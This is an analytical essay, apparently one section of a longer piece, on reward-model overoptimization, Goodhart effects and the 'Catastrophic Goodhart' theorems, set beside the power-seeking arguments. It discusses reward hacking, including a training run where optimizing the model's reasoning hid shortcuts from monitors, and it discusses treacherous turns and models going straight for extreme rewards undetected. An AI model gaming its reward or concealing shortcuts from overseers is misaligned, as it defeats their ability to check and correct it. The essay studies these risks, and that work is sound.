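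### Gao's experiment

The founding experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human raters with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and tracked the average gold reward. To put the scores on a common scale, they set the base policy's average reward to zero and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's confidence in its preferences.

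Gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, these formulas fitted the curves well:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The coefficients α and β vary smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

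The formulas also imply a point beyond which the optimized policy is worse than the base policy. For best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, gold reward returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao's team proved that if gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent noise that is normal or tightly bounded, gold reward should always rise with proxy reward. It didn't in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They thought the main cause was that optimized answers were unlike the proxy's training data.

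### What average curves can't reveal

Several mechanisms from earlier sections produce the same rise and fall in true utility: heavy-tailed independent error, error that is widest for bad outcomes, a proxy that omits part of true utility, and training that changes the outputs instead of selecting among them. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reproduced the pattern by deliberately giving the proxy reward heavy tails. Under KL regularization, gold reward rose with proxy reward and then declined. This shows that heavy tails are sufficient to produce the pattern, but not that they explain the decline in ordinary reward models.

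The exact shape of the curve is also weak evidence about the dependence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fits the results, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well.

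If proxy error is independent of true utility, best-of-n selection never does worse on average than a random pick. A best-of-n curve of true utility that drops below the base policy's average therefore rules out independence. A curve that rises and then falls only partway back is still consistent with independence. In reinforcement learning, a drop below the starting point is weaker evidence, because training can produce outputs that the base policy almost never produces.

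### The inference from light tails

Kwa and colleagues infer that proxy error and true utility are dependent, because the scores of open reward models look light-tailed and Gao's team still observed overoptimization. Kwa's team scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models, of 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

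*Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that because the measured rewards look light-tailed, the errors are probably light-tailed too. If error and utility were independent, Theorem 4 would then rule out overoptimization. The paper allows that the tails may be heavier than they look, or heavier in OpenAI's reward models, in which case Theorem 1 would explain Gao's results.

Their step from scores to errors also needs an assumption, because heavy-tailed errors and values can cancel, as noted earlier, and leave light-tailed scores. Independence excludes this, because then

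E[exp(sU)] = E[exp(sX)]·E[exp(sV)],

and if the left side is finite for some s > 0, both factors on the right are finite too. So the step is valid if error and utility are independent, which is what the argument goes on to deny.

The argument still works as a proof by contradiction. If error and utility were independent, light-tailed scores would imply light-tailed errors, and true utility would never fall. Since it does fall, they aren't independent. But without independence, we no longer have a good reason to think that the errors are light-tailed, so the argument supports dependence but not the more specific claim that the errors are both light-tailed and dependent.

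The theorem also doesn't fully match the experiment. Theorem 4 is about the ideal KL-penalized policy, whereas Gao's team mostly trained without a KL penalty. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues prove that independent error guarantees steady improvement for every distribution of V only if the error is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal error is log-concave. Error that clusters around a few separate values isn't, and it can make gold reward fall for a while even though its tails are light. I'd therefore treat the inference as a good reason to suspect dependence, not as a measurement of it.

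### Tasks with checkable answers

Tasks with checkable answers allow a more direct test of independence. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, independence means that the scores of correct and incorrect answers have the same distribution except for a constant shift. If the scores of the two groups differ in spread, the error depends on V.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance. This is evidence against independence, and the dependence is in the harmful direction.

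If both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w for correct and incorrect answers, the best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at a pool size of roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

n* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose correct answers score one standard deviation higher on average. If the scores of incorrect answers are 50% more spread out, n* is about 7. If they are 20% more spread out, n* is about 270,000, so few developers would ever see a problem.

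A larger variance doesn't prove that incorrect answers dominate the top scores. Incorrect answers range from near misses to gibberish, and very low scores for gibberish increase the variance without making any incorrect answer more likely to score highest. The formula avoids this problem only by assuming normal distributions. But in some of the real settings, accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew. Yano and colleagues also tested a rule that estimates n* from the scores alone and stops sampling when the pool reaches it. With the reward model that had the most trouble, the rule improved accuracy on the problems where more sampling lowered it.

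The code-generation failures that Gui and colleagues found in pools of 32 answers are more direct evidence. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than average, and in three of these, best-of-N did worse than a random pick from the start:

| Reward model | Change in share of correct programs from N = 1 to N = 32 |
|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | −17.1 points |
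| Starling-7B | −16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | −7.6 points |

Independent error can't produce these results. The results are the clearest evidence of harmful dependence in real reward models, although they cover only one task. In the other 59 combinations, the top answers were at least as good as average, which is compatible with both independence and harmless kinds of dependence.

Yano and colleagues think their results suggest that reward hacking is frequent, while Gui and colleagues find tail failures rare. These findings may not conflict, because a difference in spread that matters only in pools of thousands of answers would not show up in a pool of 32. The two studies also used mostly different reward models.

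A further experiment suggests that the dependence isn't a fixed property of a reward model. Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the reward model Tulu. When Tulu was given both question and answer, the highest-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, they were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. But hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format didn't cause a clear decline, so the change of format may have caused much of the problem.

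Gui and colleagues found that the spread of proxy scores in the tail was a poor predictor of which combinations would benefit from a limit on N, with an AUC of 0.355, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The accuracy of the top answers predicted this with an AUC of 0.983, and ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the tail of each prompt's proxy scores to choose how cautiously to select answers. Gui and colleagues didn't test this method, but their result is a reason to doubt that score tails alone can predict where selection will fail.

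### Errors that several models share

Developers who can't observe true utility could train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied ensembles to Gao's set-up. But disagreement can't reveal errors that all the models make, as with raters who share a bias.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures how much language models share errors on Fermi estimation questions, which ask for a rough numerical guess. The models give estimates rather than reward scores, but the true answers are known. On the main dataset, the errors of different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83. Part of this correlation arose because the models' errors followed a common trend with the size of the quantity, which is itself a dependence of error on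 value. With that trend removed, the correlation was still 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

Averaging across models therefore did not reduce the bias on this dataset. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.9. On the other three datasets, it reduced the bias by a factor of 1.00 to 1.65.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models may all respond to the same misleading feature. A reward model that predicts its own uncertainty has the same weakness if it learns to do so from the same ratings.

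If the gold reward model in an experiment overrates the same answers as the proxy, the experiment counts those answers as good. Gao's team warned that their synthetic set-up might not carry over to real human preferences, because reward models are substantially correlated with one another.

### Retraining the reward model

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refitting of the reward model. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million, and their proxy reward models 70 and 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared answers from the latest policy, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized a policy against it.

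The gap between average proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Keeping the preference data from all rounds and restarting from the original policy each time worked best. Averaging the proxies from successive rounds was not significantly better than using only the latest one.

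Most of the gains came in the first three rounds. Gao's team had predicted something similar. In their formula, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gold reward, so each round after the second adds less than the one before. The comparison is rough because restarting from the original policy doesn't fit the formula's assumptions.

Wolf and colleagues also recognized that averages miss what happens at high rewards, so they compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with the whole distribution of gold scores, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. This distance fell at first, then rose again at high KL divergence in every round. But it doesn't compare the proxy and gold scores of each output. If gold scores were symmetric around zero and the proxy gave every output the opposite score, the distance would be zero because the two distributions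 would be identical. A small distance therefore doesn't show that the proxy is accurate, although a rising one does show that something has gone wrong.

### Proxy and true reward before and after optimization

Laidlaw and colleagues come closest to comparing the joint distribution at different stages. In the five settings mentioned earlier, they plotted proxy reward against true reward for individual situations and actions, first under the base policy and then under a policy optimized for the proxy. The two rewards were positively correlated under the base policy in every environment. After optimization without a penalty, the correlation broke down. These were the falls in true reward:

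| Environment | True reward of the base policy | True reward after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 |

In the simplest case, a robot's true reward depends on how many tomato plants it waters, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The largest proxy errors therefore occur when the robot isn't watering the plants. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions.

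These results show harmful dependence under the optimized policies, but it is harder to tell whether that dependence already existed under the base policy. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the optimized policies mostly reached combinations of high proxy reward and low true reward that were very unlikely under the base policy, so a plot of the base policy's behavior would contain few or none of them.

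### The missing experiment

Few studies report the joint distribution of proxy and gold reward, and none covers every part of the test. Yano et al. and Gui et al. compare scores with correctness, which has only two levels, and don't follow a policy through training. Laidlaw et al. compare two stages but don't measure how the spread of the error changes with true reward.

The data for a better test may already exist. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. To evaluate the proxies, it scored 8,192 generated answers to each of 128 prompts with both the gold model and the proxies. This produced paired scores for about a million answers, but the paper reports only averages.

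Its main result is that the peak gain in gold reward grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explains 99.2% of the variation in the peak, but log M explains almost as much, at 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model resembles choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons. In their theoretical model, the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparison data, so it is calibrated and optimizing it never does harm on average. The fit to the peaks doesn't test this part of the model, because any decline would come after the peak.

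The same million answers could test it. Within each prompt, a researcher could calculate the two regression slopes, the spread of the error at each level of gold reward, and the average gold reward of the top-scoring answers. The three views of independence make different predictions:

- If the error is independent, very large errors are equally common at every level of gold reward.
- If the proxy is calibrated, the average gold reward at each proxy score equals that score.
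- If the dependence is harmful, very large errors are most common among bad answers.

The pool is large enough to detect fairly rare problems. A flaw that affects one answer in 12,000 would appear about 87 times.

The next step would be to train a policy against each proxy, sample its answers at several stages, and compare their average gold reward at each proxy score with the base policy's. Reweighting the base policy's answers by proxy score alone leaves this average unchanged. If the trained policy's average is lower at the same score, training has changed the mix of answers at that score, not just how often the score occurs.

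People would also have to rate some of the answers, because the gold model may share the proxy's errors. The most informative answers to rate first would be the top 0.1% by proxy score, about 1,000 answers, along with a random sample for comparison.

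## How much the theorems add to the argument for AI catastrophe

A chatbot that pads its answers is only a nuisance. The theorems interest people who worry about AI catastrophe because they seem to support a broader argument. Human values are too complicated to write down exactly, so the developers of a very capable AI system would have to give it an imperfect proxy for them. The system would search a huge range of actions for the ones that score highest on the proxy. The highest scores tend to come from outcomes that the proxy overrates, so the system would bring about results that nobody wanted and, if it were powerful enough, that nobody could undo.

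### What the theorems supply

The entry *Goodhart's Curse* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the central step in the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, gave this name to the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. An agent that searches widely can exploit the errors in its goal without any malice, and a more capable agent searches more widely and finds smaller flaws.

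The entry illustrates the optimizer's curse with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate picks a bad one about 90% of the time and averages about −$17, while a random pick averages −$5. The harm comes entirely from the dependence between error and value, because if all ten estimates had independent errors with the same distribution, choosing the highest could not do worse on average than choosing at random.

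According to the entry, the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". Two examples show why this is hard. If a proxy and a goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy. With smiles and happiness, a world with as much happiness as possible would still contain more smiles than usual, but a world full of tiny artificial smiley faces would contain no happiness. Kwa later commented on the entry that the work with Thomas had made progress on the problem.

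The theorems make one mechanism precise by giving exact conditions on tails under which selecting on a proxy picks out lucky errors and so defeats its purpose. But Arbital distinguishes two gaps, one between an AI system's estimate and the target its developers set, and another between that target and what people value. Learning closes only the first gap. In Arbital's example, developers define human values by reference to human brains. An early system is unsure what this implies, so it treats people's protests as evidence and stays cautious. A more advanced one scans a brain, concludes that the target calls for feeding people heroin, and learns nothing further from the protests.

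Independent noise is a natural model of the error in an estimate based on limited data, but the argument for catastrophe depends mostly on mistakes in the definition of the goal, for which independent noise is a much less natural model.

The theorems also assume that the system optimizes the proxy. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and argue that it fails in realistic conditions. If they are right, a trained system's goal could differ from the proxy as well as from true utility, and the theorems do not cover its difference from the proxy.

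### The dispute over the word "catastrophic"

In Theorem 5, true utility returns to the average it had before optimization. A commenter under the first of the 2023 posts objected to calling this catastrophic, because it is "where we started from". The commenter would keep the word for outcomes much worse than average, such as an AI system that uses our atoms for something else, and could imagine OpenAI reading the result as proof that the worst case does no harm.

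The authors replied that "catastrophic" echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a standard machine learning term for a model losing its ability to do one task after training on another. The model ends up not much worse than random at the first task. The authors had considered that people might take the word to mean a global catastrophe, but couldn't think of a better one.

They also questioned the commenter's baseline, which treated the average outcome as the work of a random agent that can't do much damage. Developers start from a pretrained model, and if their alignment training adds no utility, the result is no better aligned than that model was. For a superintelligent system, the authors suggested, the starting distribution might be more like irreversibly putting the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

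This reply works only if the starting distribution is bad, and the theorems don't assume that it is. Marklund and colleagues compare an uninformed agent with one that competently pursues an unrelated goal. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two agents' results.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps working as it does today. Random actions would probably do little harm, because the agent would need skill just to get a change accepted. Theorem 5 predicts wasted effort if the starting distribution consists of outcomes like these, but disaster if it consists of everything a superintelligent agent could do to the grid, most of which would be disruptive.

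Kwa and Thomas also said that the result does not model scheming. The policies behind Corollary 1 behave normally almost all the time and very rarely do something extreme, which resembles a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can safely betray its developers. But a scheming system has its own goals, understands its situation and times its betrayal to succeed. The theorems don't involve goals or awareness, and the rate at which a policy takes extreme actions is unrelated to when a coup would work.

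The commenter who thought developers could spot the enormous rewards as outliers during training also described one way a model could avoid detection. It might come to want whatever maximizes its reward, work out the reward function, and go straight to the extreme outcomes without ever having tried them in training. The commenter called this a much more specific and speculative story. Kwa was concerned that future training methods might optimize better and be harder to inspect, for example if an agent reinforces itself on situations it only simulates.

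### Whether anything follows without independence

Another commenter asked in 2024 what happens to true utility if both error and utility are heavy-tailed. Kwa answered that anything could happen, because a KL penalty barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed quantity. At an arbitrarily small KL divergence, utility could stay finite while error grows without limit, or the reverse, or utility could go to infinity while error goes to minus infinity. A definite answer requires assuming a joint distribution and a different model of optimization. With independence and threshold selection, whichever quantity has the heavier tail grows without limit and the other returns to its average, unless the tails are very similar.

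The commenter concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence", so the theory could justify almost any real outcome, including one where the error doesn't matter.

That goes too far if true utility is light-tailed, because Theorem 2 then limits how far its average can move in either direction, whatever the error is like. For a normally distributed V, a KL divergence of 0.5 allows a shift of at most one standard deviation up or down. But the limit doesn't determine the direction of the shift, and there is no such limit for heavy-tailed consequences.

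Kwa predicted, based on judgment instead of a theorem, that error will probably have the heavier tail, so strong optimization will push error to extremes. Utility will then depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are. An outcome that people have overrated by ten trillion points "does not seem especially good", so Kwa concluded that developers should not train AI systems to maximize a fixed, heavy-tailed reward function. This is a reasonable guess about outcomes with huge errors, and the argument for danger depends on it far more than on Theorem 5.

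### How much a conditional theorem should change anyone's mind

Suppose someone gives the conditions of Theorem 5 a 5% chance of describing a real AI system, and already thought there was a 60% chance that failure would follow from them. The proof raises the 60% to 100%, which adds 0.05 × 0.4, or two percentage points, to the probability that this system will fail. The proof can't add more than the probability of the conditions, so even someone who had been certain that failure would not follow should move by only five points.

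This assumes that the theorem has no bearing on systems that nearly meet its conditions. It can, but only if the conditions nearly hold for the largest errors. Suppose V has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent of V with the power-law tail 1/x³. Then suppose one outcome in a thousand is replaced by one that manipulates its judge, with a V of −5 and an error ten times as large. The correlation between error and V is still only about −0.07. But the larger errors are 1,000 times as likely to pass a very high threshold, so manipulative outcomes make up about half of those that pass. The average V among outcomes that pass approaches −2.5 instead of 0 as the threshold rises.

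How much the theorems contribute therefore depends on what someone uses them to show.

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a KL penalty always protects against a flawed reward. Corollary 1 gives one for any heavy-tailed proxy with a light-tailed V, without assuming independence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has, which seems right. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but whether V rises as the policy moves depends on the covariance of V and the proxy. RLHF probably works because that covariance is positive near the base policy.

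Refuting a guarantee is useful, but it doesn't show that the failure is hard to avoid. Developers can prevent this one by capping the reward. For Atari games, they commonly clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping doesn't always work. An agent that trades stocks should care about profit, which is heavy-tailed, and capping its reward would remove its reason to account for huge gains and losses.

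**Predicting that failure is typical.** This requires conditions that real systems often meet. Theorem 5 needs independence, so it can't support the prediction alone.

In one set-up, failure is unavoidable even if proxy error and true utility are not independent. Suppose developers maximize σ(E[U]) − β·KL, where σ is a function with an upper limit, such as a sigmoid. If the proxy U is heavy-tailed, a policy can bring the σ term arbitrarily close to its limit with almost no KL divergence. Every nearly optimal policy must then have a tiny KL divergence and, if V is light-tailed, almost the same average V as the base policy. But the set-up is unusual because it caps the average reward instead of each answer's reward. Capping each answer's reward would remove the heavy tail and so prevent the failure.

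Marklund and colleagues predict harm without assuming that the error is independent of value. Their model instead assumes that, given the true reward function, the proxy carries no further information about the environment. Roughly, this means the designers can't tailor the objective to what the agent will be able to do. Developers who watch an agent find a loophole and then rewrite the objective are using that kind of information. The result is therefore most worrying for an objective that nobody can revise in time.

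Theorems 4 and 6 assume independence, so they don't fully support the statement in Thomas and Kwa's 2023 summary that with light-tailed error "you can go full speed ahead". Without independence, true utility can fall without limit even when the error is light-tailed, as the jointly normal example with a negative slope showed. Majka and El-Mhamdi's light-tailed result doesn't establish the claim either, because it covers only jointly normal variables.

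Reassurance is also the riskiest use of the theorems. A developer who wrongly believes that failure is typical will be more cautious than necessary, but one who samples a reward model's scores, finds light tails and optimizes harder as a result could be making a harmful mistake that the samples would not reveal.

### A parallel dispute about power-seeking

Philosophers have raised similar objections to a group of theorems about power-seeking. In the best-known paper, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent that moves between states with different rewards. Being shut down is a single state that the agent can never leave. A very patient agent might be able to settle permanently in the shutdown state or in any of nine others. If we shuffle the ten rewards among these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a tenth of the shuffles, so most reward functions favor avoiding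 it. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) argues that these theorems give no strong direct support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. That claim requires a wide range of agents to want so much power that getting it would permanently disempower people. The theorems show something weaker, for instance that keeping options open usually helps an agent achieve its goals.

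Thorstad tests the counting argument by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With 91 such states and the nine others, 91% of shuffles would send the patient agent to Dreamland. If we trust the counting, adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger. But if we think a sophisticated agent would see the 91 states as much the same, we can no longer infer anything from shutdown being only one state.

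Several of these objections apply to the Goodhart theorems too. The theorems prove that utility returns to its starting value, but the argument needs a disaster. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. Capping the reward is an easy fix, like Dreamland, although the stock-trading example shows its limits. Thorstad also objects to "designer neutrality", which is treating reward functions as if nobody had used judgment in choosing them. Independence is a similar assumption of ignorance, since it treats errors as unrelated to value when the designers, the raters and the optimizer all influence both.

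Shuffling the rewards makes the alarming conclusion easier to reach, because harmful states outnumber harmless ones, whereas independent error makes it harder to reach by ruling out any result worse than the starting point. Critics can therefore call Theorem 5 unrealistic, but they can't say that it assumes the harm it is meant to prove.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point about counting with someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street, who could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values over the four options favor a crime, but that doesn't make a crime likely. The objection is weaker against threshold selection. If an optimizer draws from a fixed pool, the number of bad outcomes with high scores in the pool determines how likely it is to select one. How strongly the objection applies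 to a trained system depends on whether the system is more like a draw from a pool or a person with a settled character.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is a partial reply. Tarsney accepts that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general proof, and tries to supply one that allows any ranking of final outcomes. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by a probability distribution that favors no outcome over another. Under this assumption, power is useful for most goals, but many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the goals. The result is more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

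Joe Carlsmith, whose version of the power-seeking argument Thorstad criticizes, makes a similar concession. For systems that could not take over easily, Carlsmith sees "mostly a catalogue of challenges" rather than a very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking. The argument gets stronger for systems that could take over very easily and in many ways.

In an online debate with Turner, Richard Ngo argued that studying optimal policies was misguided because the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex. Turner defended the approach, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that the theorems are informative about the goals an agent represents internally, not about optimal policies for a reward function. The same doubt applies to Theorem 4, which describes the exact optimum of a penalized objective, because gradient descent may never reach that optimum.

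### Reward hacking without the theorems

There are reasons to worry apart from the theorems. When the commenter asked why error should have the heavier tail, Kwa answered that Goodhart's law is common in the real world and that reinforcement learning often produces reward hacking with very high scores. Kwa added that most things work only because people can notice when their metrics stop tracking what matters and correct them. Errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model were as smart as the policy and developers kept updating it.

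In the 2026 training run that Google analyzed, training on the model's written reasoning made that reasoning look cleaner while solutions that resembled reward hacking became more common. The measure had stopped tracking what it was meant to track, and this conclusion requires no assumption about tails or independence. The case also weakens the reassuring part of Kwa's point. People can correct a metric only if they notice that it has gone wrong, and the share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned more than tripled.

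It also bears on Thorstad's doubt that examples from very simple systems, such as the robot that flipped a red block over instead of stacking it, scale up to catastrophe. Thorstad argues that language models understand a great deal about morality and instructions, so they should be less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

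That shows how the model answers when asked. The model in Google's run could presumably also have explained why a programmer shouldn't cheat on a test, but it took shortcuts anyway. A model that understands a goal may still not act on it when training rewards something else.

Still, cheating on a coding task is far less serious than disempowering humanity. Marklund and colleagues, who argue that capable agents with fixed objectives tend toward catastrophe, accept that most reported reward hacking is benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective. We would expect to see minor reward hacking whether or not advanced systems will be catastrophic, so more examples of it are only weak evidence either way. Evidence about whether the fixes keep working as models become more capable would be more informative. In Google's case, the obvious fix of not training on the reasoning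 would preserve a way of spotting shortcuts, but it would not remove the model's incentive to take them.
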